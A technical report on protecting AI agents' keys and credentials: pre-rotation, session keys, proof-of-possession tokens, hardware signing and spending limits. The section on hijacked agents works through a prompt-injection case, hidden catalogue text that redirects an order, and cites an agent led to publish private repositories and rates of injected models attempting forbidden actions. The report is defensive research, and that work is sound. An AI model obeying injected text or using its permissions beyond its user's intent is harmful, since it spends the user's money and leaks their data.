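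A person who signs payments may also notice an unfamiliar payee or a changed bank account. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), in which the identity company ChainIT describes its own protocol, points out that an agent's payment has no such person to check it. Monitoring software could do some of this, but many operators don't have it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs. Organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

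Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour can't identify an agent at all, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. This seems too strong for an agent with a narrow job. If the purchasing agent has sent every order to one warehouse for a year, a supplier has good reason to question an order for a different address. The survey itself lists behavioural checks as a partial defence against hijacking.

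Copying is a bigger obstacle to detecting theft. Theft is the obvious explanation when one person's key signs from two cities at once, but an agent's key may do so because the operator started a second copy. As Otsuka and colleagues note, nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy of an API key or a program from another, and hundreds of copies can present the same credential. In the survey data they cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. These organisations may mistake a thief's machine for another copy of the agent.

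Agents can also create other agents. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a GLEIF working paper, predicts that agents will work in groups, on many sub-tasks and with limited lifespans. Their operators would have to grant and withdraw authority frequently, perhaps in the middle of a task. A procedure that begins with three people collecting keys from three places would be too slow for this.

### When there is nothing to rotate

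Rotation preserves an identity, and a short session may not have one worth preserving.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a key at 09:00 that expires at 09:15, and must obtain fresh authorisation elsewhere for the next one. A thief copies the first key immediately, but the company doesn't find out for six hours, by which time the agent has used 24 keys. Committing in advance to the stolen key's successor would have protected only the session that ended at 09:15.

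The fresh authorisation is essential. If the 09:00 key were enough to authorise the 09:15 key, a thief who stole it could keep authorising new keys all day, and the short-lived keys would amount to one long-lived key. An issuer could prevent this by checking the program, without a commitment to the next key.

With a 12-hour key, the company would discover the theft while the key still worked, but it would only need to cancel the session and start another. No supplier depends on the old session, so the company wouldn't have to prove that the new one is its successor.

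GLEIF treats its witnesses' keys this way. The key for a witness's identifier can't be rotated, so if someone steals it, the operator abandons the identifier and adds a new witness to the pool, while the remaining witnesses keep the pool reliable.

An agent that has dealt with the same supplier for a year, however, may have 30 days' credit, a discount earned by a record of paid invoices, and permission to book deliveries without asking. If these terms are attached to the agent's identifier, abandoning the identifier means negotiating them again. GLEIF's rules describe the same problem for an organisation that loses a root identity and has to rebuild its reputation under a new one.

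Several designs aim to avoid this problem. *NostrAgent* (2026) uses pre-rotation so that an agent can change a suspect key without losing the permissions and endorsements it has received. *SoulAuth* (2026) requires that the identity stay the same when a credential changes, and *InterSAGE* (2026) combines a persistent identity with credentials that expire.

An agent has weaker continuity than a person. An officer who changes keys is still the same officer, whereas an operator may have changed the agent's model, instructions and tools since the supplier last dealt with it. GLEIF's working paper suggests keeping the identifier stable and recording the period for which each configuration had permission to act. A valid rotation shows that the operator approved the new key, but not that the agent will behave as it did before.

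### The cost of logging every key

Many operators will want both an identity that lasts for years and keys that last for minutes. The most direct way to combine them is to treat every key change as a rotation. For a company with 1,000 agents and 15-minute keys, this means:

```
changes per agent = 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 a day
changes in total  = 1,000 × 96   = 96,000 a day, about 1.1 a second
```

Each key rotation adds a permanent entry to an agent's log. With five witnesses, the entries would need up to 480,000 receipts a day. A supplier that hadn't heard from one of the agents for 30 days would have to check 2,880 rotations before accepting an order. If each rotation had one signature and four receipts, the supplier would have to check 14,400 signatures.

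The computation is manageable. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, reports that a Rust program verified a short signed token in 0.049 milliseconds. At that speed, the supplier could check all 14,400 signatures in about 0.7 seconds.

GLEIF's working paper estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond when the verifier has already saved the relevant keys and revocation records, but several seconds when it has to fetch them from witnesses. At 28 million payments a day, the checks would occupy less than one full-time server with saved data and thousands without it. However, relying on saved data delays the discovery of a revocation. If an agent's key changes every 15 minutes, a supplier's saved copy goes out of date 96 times a day, and a supplier that updates hourly could be four keys behind.

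The security problem is worse, because next keys needed 96,000 times a day would all have to be online, where a thief can attack them.

The alternative is to log only changes to a longer-lived identity key, and to let this key authorise session keys that never enter the log. In the following construction, A0 is the identity key and S is a session key:

```
session = (identifier, public key S, supplier, valid 09:00 to 09:15)
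          signed with A0

order   = (identifier, parts, quantity, time)
          signed with S
```

The supplier checks the agent's log to confirm that A0 is current, then checks the expiry time, A0's signature on the session and S's signature on the order. The table compares the two arrangements for 1,000 agents, assuming the company rotates each identity key once a month.

| | Every key change logged | Session keys not logged |
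|---|---|---|
| New session keys a day | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Log entries a day | 96,000 | About 33 |
| Receipts from five witnesses a day | 480,000 | About 167 |
| Rotations in one agent's log after a year | 35,040 | 12 |

A0 must not be on the agent's host, because malicious code there could copy it and authorise its own sessions. The company could put A0 in a separate service that confirms what is running on the host before signing a session. The committed next key would stay offline, as before, and only S would be on the host. A thief who copied S would then face the same limit as a thief with a 15-minute token, and could get round it in the same ways.

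The supplier has to enforce the time limit itself, because a thief with A0 could sign a year-long session. It should reject any session longer than 15 minutes and check at each order that A0 is still current.

The shorter log gives the company less visibility. If a thief uses A0 to authorise false sessions, those sessions don't appear in any public record, and only the suppliers that receive them can report them. Suppliers should therefore keep the signed session with each order as evidence in case of a dispute.

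### Two layered designs

Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar hierarchy for payments. Each agent has a permanent identifier and a registration record that lists its operator, software and permitted tools. A *workload key* sits below these. The operator can replace this key, which stays in protected hardware or a key-management service. It authorises a session key that lasts for one session or less.

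The session key can't make a payment by itself. For each payment, a separate control system checks the payee, the amount and the agent's remaining budget, then issues an authorisation that covers only that transaction and lasts seconds or minutes. In the paper's example, a procurement agent may pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A thief with the agent's session key could still propose payments within those limits, so the design caps misuse but doesn't prevent it. Blackburn and colleagues accept that the design can't stop malicious code inside the genuine workload from using the key, and they report no measurements.

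A committed next key would belong at the workload key level, because the workload key outlives the session and authorises the keys below it. The registration record could include the hash of an offline key that must approve any replacement of the workload key. But the registry is an issuer, so the commitment would matter mainly if someone deceived the registry or broke into it, and only if services checked the commitment themselves.

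Prakash's protocol gives long-lived and short-lived agents different kinds of identifier. A long-lived agent's identifier leads to a document on its operator's website that lists the agent's public keys and each key's validity dates. In one example, a key is valid for three months. To rotate keys, the operator lists a new key whose dates overlap the old key's.

A short-lived sub-agent has a *self-certifying* identifier, which is its public key. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to compare prices for 200 bearings. It generates a key pair for a sub-agent and signs a statement that lets the sub-agent search one catalogue for ten minutes. The supplier can read the key from the identifier, so nobody has to register the sub-agent or look it up. The sub-agent can't rotate its key, because a new key would be a new identifier. It doesn't need to, because anyone who steals the key can only search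 that catalogue until the ten minutes are up.

The extra checking adds little data or delay. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs with a real language model, in which one agent delegated to another, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran the tests on a single computer, so the times don't include real network delays.

The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, but none used a stolen private key. The attackers tried expired tokens, altered tokens and wider permissions than they had received. The first version's main defense against key theft is tokens that last less than an hour. Operators can publish a list of revoked keys, but neither of Prakash's implementations checks it. A thief who has the long-lived agent's key can keep signing new tokens, so their short lifetime helps only after the operator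 removes the key from the document.

Here, a committed next key would go in the document on the website. The agent signs that document with its own key, and Prakash says this exposes a forgery by someone who has taken over the site. But this works only if the verifier already knows the genuine key, because a forger could list a different key and sign with that. Prakash acknowledges that the protocol has no defence if the attacker also has the agent's private key. A hash of the next key would help in both cases, but only for verifiers that had already saved it. Verifiers seeing the document for the first time would still be at risk unless the identifier contained a hash of the first document, as in did:webvh.

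### Many copies of one agent

Suppose the company runs 50 copies of the purchasing agent during its annual stocktaking, each on its own host. If they all share one key, a thief needs to break into only one host to steal it. If each host has a 1% chance of a break-in that month, independently of the others, the thief has about a 40% chance of getting the key. The supplier can't tell which copy leaked it, and the company can't cut off one copy without cutting off the other 49. A rotation has to reach every copy before the grace window closes, or the ones it misses will stop working.

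Copies that share a key can't safely write to a shared log either, because two copies writing at the same time would produce conflicting entries. If the copies also shared a next key and two of them rotated independently, verifiers would see two valid versions of the same event, as they would after a theft. One service therefore has to write the log for all 50 copies.

If each copy has its own identity, a theft affects only one copy, and the company can shut that copy down without stopping the others. But the company would have to protect 50 next keys, most of them for copies that would finish before their first rotation. The supplier would also receive orders from 50 identifiers it had never seen.

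A common parent that the supplier knows solves the second problem, and Trust over IP describes delegation as a way to spread signing across many keys. Each copy would still have its own log and its own next key, so this suits copies that run for months. GLEIF's working paper proposes a similar arrangement for payment agents, in which the officer who authorises an agent would delegate its identifier. It leaves open whether such an agent could delegate to sub-agents or whether each would need separate approval. GLEIF's rules currently forbid credential issuers to delegate their identities further, although according to a note this may change so that signing can scale up.

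Session keys are simpler for agent copies that last minutes. The service that holds A0 signs 50 sessions, each for a different key, and the company needs only one log and one commitment. A thief who steals one session key can impersonate one copy for up to 15 minutes.

In a routine rotation from A0 to A1, the supplier can let existing sessions run out, so no copy has to stop work. If A0 is stolen, the thief may have signed some sessions, so the supplier has to end every session that A0 authorised, including the genuine ones. This interrupts all the copies, and the company then needs 50 new sessions signed with A1. The service can sign them within seconds once the company has retrieved its offline key and published the rotation.

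Spending limits need to cover all the copies together. If each of the 50 could spend $5,000 without approval, their combined limit would be $250,000, and a thief with A0 could raise it further by authorising more copies. Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by reserving money from a shared budget before approving any payment. In their example, two requests for $4,000 arrive at once when $5,000 is left for the month, and the system approves only one. A thief's copy would draw on the same budget, so authorising more copies would not give the thief more to spend.

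## Tests of pre-rotation in an agent identity system

Oliver Larsen and Mahyar Tourchi Moghaddam, of the University of Southern Denmark, built pre-rotation into an identity system for AI agents and tested it against a simulated key thief. Their paper, *NostrAgent*, uses an example similar to the purchasing agent. An operator runs a forecasting agent, which creates a sub-agent to fetch weather data, gives it read-only access for 24 hours, and pays a data service for each query. If the operator suspects someone has stolen the forecasting agent's key, the operator needs to replace it without losing the sub-agent's permission, the forecasting agent's reputation among other agents, or the access already paid for.

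### How NostrAgent rotates a key

The system runs on Nostr, a protocol in which programs publish signed messages, called events, to servers called relays. A relay stores events and sends them to anyone who asks, but the authors' signatures prevent it from forging them. Relays don't copy events to each other, so an agent has to publish every event to every relay its partners might read.

Each agent publishes an identity declaration that lists its abilities and network addresses. The declaration also contains the commitment, which uses the standard hash function SHA-256. If the purchasing company used this system, it would rotate from key 0 to key 1 by publishing two events:

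```
first event  = (status: rotated)
               signed with private key 0

second event = (status: active, previous key: public key 0, rotation proof)
               signed with private key 1

rotation proof = signature with private key 1 over
                 SHA256(public key 0, public key 1, time)
```

As in KERI, the supplier checks public key 1 against the commitment in the earlier declaration. The rotation proof can't replace this check, because a thief who holds key 0 could produce a valid proof for a key X.

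The default grace window is 3,600 seconds, which gives the new events time to reach every relay.

### Test design and results

Larsen and Moghaddam ran their prototype on one computer with three relays, each in its own container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine). They timed each operation 100 times and discarded the first ten runs as a warm-up.

| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
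|---|---|---|
| Rotating a key and publishing the events through the relays | 236 ms | 290 ms |
| Publishing a revocation until all three relays show it | 337 ms | 392 ms |

The second row shows how quickly the relays pass on the news. It doesn't show how soon a service stops accepting a stolen key.

The researchers also listed 19 ways the system could fail and tested 17 of them. In the key-theft test, the verifier rejected the simulated thief's rotation and accepted the operator's. In a test of key loss, the identity's history remained valid after the operator used the committed key to recover. Verifying a chain of four delegations took only 0.062 milliseconds.

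In the only test that used the open internet, the researchers published events to five public relays. Three accepted them, and the other two were unreachable. An operator that relies on public relays therefore can't assume news of a rotation will reach all of them in a third of a second.

### What a thief can still do

The default grace window, which let the thief make 600 extra calls in the earlier comparison, is more than 10,000 times as long as the 337 milliseconds a revocation took to reach the relays. The company could choose a shorter window, but suppliers that fetch new events less often might then reject genuine calls. *NostrAgent* does not describe an emergency rotation that skips the window.

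The company could stop the thief sooner by publishing a new version of its delegation marked as revoked. In this system, an agent's authority comes from a delegation that the operator signs, and services check the chain of delegations back to the operator. Any supplier that fetched the revoked version would therefore refuse the thief's next order. But revocation would also stop the genuine agent and all its sub-agents. The design also allows suppliers to check saved copies offline, and those suppliers would miss the revocation until they updated their copies.

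The system has no witnesses, so nobody compares what different relays hold. During the grace window, a thief could use the stolen key to publish one event to two relays and a conflicting event to a third, and suppliers reading different relays would see different histories. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their system can't detect this. They assume most of the relays the operator controls are honest, and suggest that verifiers query as many relays as they can.

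The design may also allow an attack on the commitment. A KERI identifier is usually a hash of the first event, so it fixes the first commitment. In NostrAgent, the operator chooses the agent's name, and a newer declaration signed with the same key replaces the older one. A thief with key 0 could therefore try to publish a new declaration containing the hash of key X. A supplier that had saved the original commitment could refuse it, but one looking up the agent for the first time might find only the thief's version. The published results cover competing rotations and don't mention this attack.

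If a thief steals both the current key and the next key, the operator can't recover the identity. The prototype has a single next key, with no threshold that would require several. The researchers assume the operator keeps its keys safe, so their tests don't measure how hard the next key would be to steal.

### What happens to a sub-agent's permission

*NostrAgent* is inconsistent about whether rotation preserves delegations. The design section states that the operator can rotate a suspect key without losing the sub-agent's delegation, and the conclusion also states that delegations are preserved. In the failure tests, however, rotation invalidated the delegations signed with the old key, and the agent had to reissue them with the new one. The discussion section confirms this behavior.

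The two accounts are compatible only if "without losing" means the agent can replace the delegation before the grace window closes. Suppose the purchasing agent has allowed a sub-agent to search a supplier's catalogue until 17:00, and the company rotates the agent's key at 11:00. The supplier accepts the old delegation until noon. If the agent issues a new one by then, the sub-agent can keep working. Otherwise its first search after noon fails and the task stops unfinished, even though the original permission ran until 17:00.

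The company's own delegation to the agent names the agent's old public key, so the company would have to reissue that as well. With 50 sub-agents, 51 new delegations are needed, and more if the sub-agents have passed on some of their authority. Publishing them is quick. In a test with 200 events, the median time was 0.95 milliseconds. It is harder to keep track of which tasks are running and make sure each one has a valid chain before noon.

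Invalidating the old delegations is still safer after a theft because, as with session keys, the thief may have signed some of them.

Access that the agent has paid for may have the same problem. The credential it receives after paying contains its public key, and the service checks that this key matches the caller's. After a rotation the new key would not match, so the agent might have to pay again unless the service accepted the link between the two keys. Larsen and Moghaddam report no test of this. They say that endorsements from other agents survive a rotation, but their list of failure tests doesn't include a separate test of that either.

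### How much the tests establish

The tests show that the commitment check works against a simple thief and that rotation is fast enough for agents. But rotation takes 236 milliseconds, only about a hundred-thousandth of the seven-hour exposure window in the earlier example.

The tests didn't measure how long an operator would take to notice the theft, or how much money or data the thief could take in the meantime. None of them involved a language model working on a real task while under attack. The services in the tests could process NostrAgent's events. A supplier that accepts only API keys or OAuth tokens would need new software or a gateway, and the tests don't cover either.

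Larsen and Moghaddam point out that their setup had only five agents and no real network delays. They compared NostrAgent with other systems by analysing published designs, not by running them. Their results therefore can't show whether a committed next key limits damage better than short-lived tokens from an ordinary issuer.

A more informative experiment would assign the same purchasing task to identical agents, giving some pre-rotated keys and others 15-minute tokens. At a random moment, the experimenters would copy everything on an agent's host and let an attacking program use it. To measure misuse and takeover separately, they could count the orders suppliers accepted from the attacker and record whether the operator kept the account.

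### Auths, another implementation

Auths is an open-source project that gives developers and AI agents identities based on KERI's ideas. It stores each identity's key event log in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Its core packages use their own data format, and a separate package translates between that format and KERI's standard one.

The key rotation code in Auths' *rotation.rs* checks the next key against the latest commitment in the log. One automated test attempts a rotation to an unrelated key and confirms that the software rejects it. Another performs two rotations in a row and checks that the resulting log is valid.

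The refusal test covers only the operator's side. A thief would write a false rotation with different software and send it straight to the supplier, so the protection depends on the code that reads the log. According to the documentation in Auths' *validate.rs*, this code checks the signatures, the links between events and the commitments.

The way Auths stores the next key is a weakness for agents. A second file, also called *rotation.rs*, contains a fuller rotation procedure that saves the new current key and the new next key in the same keychain, a protected store for secrets, and encrypts them with the same passphrase. This may be acceptable for a developer who types the passphrase at each rotation, but an unattended agent has nobody to type it. The Auths Python package lets the operator supply the passphrase through an environment variable and use a file where the system has no keychain.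 If an agent's identity were set up this way, malicious code that could read the variable and the file would get both keys, and the commitment would give no protection.

The same procedure writes the rotation to the log before it saves the new next key. According to a comment in the code, the save can fail after the log write has succeeded, in which case the operator should run the rotation again with the same key. But if the program crashed between the two steps, the log could contain a commitment to a key that nobody had saved. The identity could then never rotate again, unless the operator could remove the entry before anyone else saw it. Saving the new key first would avoid this.

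Auths' *agent_identity.rs* creates agent identities without asking a person for input. The operator can set an expiry time and name the human who authorised the agent. The code can store the identity on disk or tie it to a single run of the program, in which case rotation has little use. The tests in this file check configuration text and storage names, and none rotates an agent's key.

Auths' KERI library also supports delegated identities. Its default policy for checking logs requires at least 24 hours between rotations and includes no identity that can override this in an emergency. Suppose a supplier applied that policy and the company had routinely rotated its key at 08:00. If a thief copied the new key at 09:00 and the company found out at 11:00, the supplier would refuse another rotation until 08:00 the next day. At ten calls a minute, the thief could make 12,600 more calls in those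 21 hours. The policy is configurable, but an operator that wanted to rotate keys hourly would need suppliers to change it.

The Auths project also offers a gateway for MCP servers that refuses an agent's calls once they exceed a budget or time limit, such as the $5 and 30 minutes in the documentation's example. These limits could reduce misuse, but the documentation reports no attack tests.

The developers now call this version of Auths an experimental predecessor and say they never released it as a supported product. They describe its successor as "prelaunch and pre-audit". The new core software can replay a KERI log offline and check each rotation against its commitment, but it doesn't store private keys, so operators will still have to arrange separate storage for the next key.

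## Hijacked agents, and defences that make a copied credential useless

A thief who copies a key uses it from another machine. An attacker can also leave the key where it is and get the agent to use it on their behalf.

### Misdirecting the agent that holds the key

Suppose a supplier's catalogue lets outside sellers write their own product descriptions. In white text on a white background, one seller writes that pumps now ship only through a regional depot and gives an address. The purchasing agent reads the description while comparing prices and passes the text to its model, which outputs an order for forty pumps to be sent to that address. The agent signs the order with its genuine key, and the supplier ships the pumps to the seller's accomplice.

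This is prompt injection, but here the attacker does not need to see a secret. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the cause as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, but has no right to decide what the agent does for its user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the result as an authorisation bypass, because someone without permission has used the agent's permission at the tool service. The same service can supply the hidden text and receive the resulting call, as the catalogue does here.

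Filtering the text is unlikely to solve the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can make an attack harder but may never be able to rule it out. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them.

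In a 2025 incident that Ganesan reviews, a malicious entry in a public GitHub project caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker did not need to copy the agent's token, which covered every repository the user could reach.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports how often 27 models attempted a forbidden action when hidden text presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 19% for 15 flagship models and 60% for 12 cheaper ones, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Wording also affected the rate, which for GLM-4.7 rose from 28% with a crude instruction to 100% with a plausible one. The tests came from one author and gave each model a single turn, so they don't predict how often a deployed agent would attempt such an action. They suggest, however, that an operator who chooses a cheap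 model for a high-volume agent may be accepting a much higher risk.

Rotation does not stop this kind of misuse. If the company notices the false order, rotates to key 1 and installs it, the agent may read the same description the next morning and sign another order with key 1. The supplier's checks all pass because the rotation and the signature are both genuine. The company has to stop the agent, remove the text or restrict what the agent can order.

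Pre-rotation still prevents a takeover. The hidden text might contain an instruction to change the key on the company's account, which would work under the supplier's original rule. With a commitment, the agent can't supply the next key unless it can get a signature from the store that holds it.

### What a key-bound token requires

Key-bound tokens deal with copying. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify how the binding works:

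1. The agent's host creates a key pair, K, and asks the authorisation server for a token. It attaches a *proof*, a short message signed with private key K.
2. The server checks the proof and ties the access token to public key K, for instance by putting a hash of the key in the token.
3. For each call, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The tool service checks the token and the proof before it accepts the call.

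```
proof = (public key K, unique number, method, web address, time,
         H(access token))
        signed with private key K

accept_call(call, token, proof):
    1. the token is genuine and has not expired
    2. signature_is_valid(proof.public_key, proof)
    3. proof.method and proof.address match the call
    4. proof.time is recent
    5. proof.token_hash        == H(token)
    6. H(proof.public_key)     == the key hash tied to the token
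```

The method is the kind of web request, such as fetching a page or submitting an order.

Check 6 fails if a thief with a copied token signs a proof with a different key, X. A thief who has also captured one of the agent's proofs can reuse it only for the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service considers it recent. The service can also record each proof's unique number and refuse any proof that reuses one.

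The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which here is the order. Anyone who captured a token with a fresh, unused proof could attach both to an order for different goods. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to prevent such a capture. In the running example, the purchasing agent signs the whole order, which prevents this substitution.

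Protection also depends on whether the tool service supports DPoP. Fett and colleagues expect a service without that support to ignore the binding and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

If the thief copies private key K as well, all six checks pass. A public client's refresh token is tied to the same key, so a thief with both can also obtain new access tokens. To replace K, the company has to authorise the agent again, because the server accepts that refresh token only with a proof signed by K. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a way for a client to change its key without interrupting active use. Any such procedure needs a rule about who may authorise the change, and a committed next key could provide one.

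### Keys that the agent never sees

The next step is to make the private key hard to copy. *InterSAGE* gives signing to a separate trusted component, called the kernel. The agent's own software can ask the kernel for a signature but never receives the key. The design has three tiers of protection:

| Tier | Where the key is | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A file that only one user account can open | Development and testing |
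| 2 | The operating system's keychain | Production |
| 3 | A hardware enclave | Systems that need high assurance |

According to *InterSAGE*, the key stays inside the kernel's boundary at every tier. At the lowest tier, this holds only if malicious code can't run under the account that owns the key file. Otherwise the code can read the key, as it did at 09:00.

Ganesan applies the same idea to existing services. The Agent Authenticator is a background program that runs outside the agent's account and creates a separate key in secure hardware for each service, so a key for one service doesn't work at another. The software that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so an agent following a hidden instruction can't obtain a signature for the real service and send it to a fake one. Every signed login contains a counter, and if the counter doesn't rise, the service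 revokes the credential because someone may have cloned it. After a successful login, the service issues a short-lived token bound to the key.

Ganesan expects that this arrangement would have left the "s1ngularity" code nothing to collect. This judgement is based on the incident reports, because nobody has yet built the full system.

An intruder who can't copy a hardware-held key may still be able to use it. As Fett and colleagues point out, code running inside the client can request new proofs while the client is online and send them to the attacker's own machine. The Agent Authenticator tries to prevent this by signing only for processes it launched. An administrator on the host can defeat that check. Malicious code that the agent starts, perhaps by installing an infected package, would probably pass it, and so would a misdirected agent.

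The hardware does end the exposure sooner. Suppose an intruder enters the host at 09:00 and the company shuts the host down at 15:00. At ten calls a minute, the intruder can place 3,600 orders in that time, as many as a thief with a copied key could. But shutting down the host ends the intruder's access at every supplier at once. If the key had been copied, the company would have to rotate it and wait for the slowest supplier to learn of the change.

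The one exception is that the intruder could have used the hardware before 15:00 to sign proofs with future dates and saved them for later. A service can make these proofs useless by requiring each one to include a recent random value that the service supplied. Without that requirement, the saved proofs still work only with one particular access token, and only until it expires.

### Reducing the loss per minute

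The cost of misuse depends on what each accepted call can do, as well as on how long the misuse lasts:

```
loss = exposure window × accepted orders per minute × average value of an order
```

Pre-rotation can shorten only the first term, and only after someone notices the theft. At ten orders a minute averaging $200 each, the thief spends $2,000 a minute, or $720,000 in six hours. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the thief after 25 orders, or two and a half minutes. The limit works equally well against a copied key, an intruder on the host and a misdirected agent. It also blocks the company's genuine orders for the rest of the day, so the company is likely to notice the problem.

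Narrow permissions can eliminate some losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it cannot send email. If the supplier delivers only to the company's own warehouses, the forty pumps arrive at one of them and the company has to pay for their return. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the outside party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a session that reads sellers' descriptions could not place orders.

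Common agent software doesn't impose such restrictions by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let an operator choose which tools an agent may use, but none checked by default whether the amount or payee in a call was allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, compares each proposed call with rules that the operator wrote and the model can't change. The tool and any restricted values, such as the payee, must be on separate approved lists, and the amount must be below a ceiling. Calls with lasting effects also need a one-time label, so a repeated request doesn't take effect twice. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

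In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, but ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get round the rules and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. An earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount, because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. The tests support the basic design, but they are small, and the attacking model had only 40 tries.

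ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call. With a $500 ceiling, an attacker could still spend $5,000 a minute by placing ten orders each minute, so the company also needs a running budget like the one in Blackburn and colleagues' payment system.

A check inside the agent's own software can stop a misdirected agent, but it can't stop a thief with a copied key, who calls the supplier directly. To stop the thief, either the supplier has to enforce the limit, or the company has to keep the credential only in a gateway and route all calls through it.

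The company can require a person to approve unusual actions. In the Agent Authenticator, a *mandate* signed by a named person lists the services and actions open to the agent, and which actions need fresh approval. When the agent attempts one of those, that person sees a summary on a phone or other device and signs it. The signature covers only that action, so an intruder on the agent's host cannot forge the approval or reuse it for another action.

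Approval works only if people read the requests. At ten orders a minute, sending even 1% of them for approval would produce 144 requests a day. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this with attacks that flood someone with login prompts until they accept one. The company would do better to ask only about rare events, such as a new delivery address.

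### The defences compared

The table shows what each defence would do alone, assuming that the next key is offline and that the supplier checks key-bound tokens and enforces the limits. Without a defence, the supplier accepts a key change from anyone with the agent's current credential. The limits include a ban on changing keys with that credential, so the company has to use a separate login to change them.

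| Event | Harm | Pre-rotation | Key-bound token | Hardware-held key | Limits and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | Misuse | No effect | Prevents it | No effect | Reduce it |
| | Takeover | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect | Prevent it |
| Copied private key | Misuse | Ends it once services learn of the rotation | No effect | Prevents the copying | Reduce it |
| | Takeover | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents the copying | Prevent it |
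| Full control of the host | Misuse | No effect while the intruder remains | No effect | Ends it when the intruder loses access | Reduce it |
| | Takeover | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | Prevent it |
| Misdirected agent | Misuse | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |
| | Takeover | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | Prevent it |
| Compromised issuer | Misuse | Prevents it only if services check the key event log themselves | No effect | No effect | Reduce it only if services set the limits themselves |
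| | Takeover | Prevents it only if services check the key event log themselves | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A compromised issuer defeats most of these defences because it can bind a new token to the attacker's key. Ganesan leaves a compromised identity provider out of scope, and *InterSAGE* does the same for theft of its registry's root key. A committed next key offers protection in this case that the other defences lack, though only at services willing to act as verifiers.

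### Whether pre-rotation is worth adding

Suppose the purchasing company already has the other defences. The agent's key is in hardware, its tokens last 15 minutes, and the supplier caps the agent's daily spending and changes keys only after an administrator logs in. A thief on the agent's host could not then take over the account. A committed next key would help only if someone also got past the administrator's login, and even then the supplier could restore the account after a phone call. The company would also have to look after an offline key, and losing that key could lock it out for good. The most likely remaining loss is from a misdirected agent spending up to the daily limit, which pre-rotation would not reduce.

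The argument for combining pre-rotation with the other defences is that it can stop attacks they miss. An attacker who steals the administrator's login or deceives the support desk can get past the ban on key changes, but not past a commitment to the next key, provided the supplier refuses to override it.

A company also needs a way to replace a key that can't leave its device, because it can't back the key up and will lose it if the device breaks. An issuer can register a new key. An agent with a self-managed identity has no issuer, but its operator can use the committed key to authorise a new signing key on another device, because the rotation doesn't require the old key.

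For a company with four suppliers that know it, the case against pre-rotation is stronger than the case for it, and spending the money on delivery restrictions and a daily budget would prevent more loss. Pre-rotation is more useful for an agent that deals with hundreds of services under one identifier, because its operator could publish one rotation instead of recovering hundreds of accounts, provided that the services checked the log. If no issuer can restore the identity, none of the other defences can replace pre-rotation once a thief has the current key.
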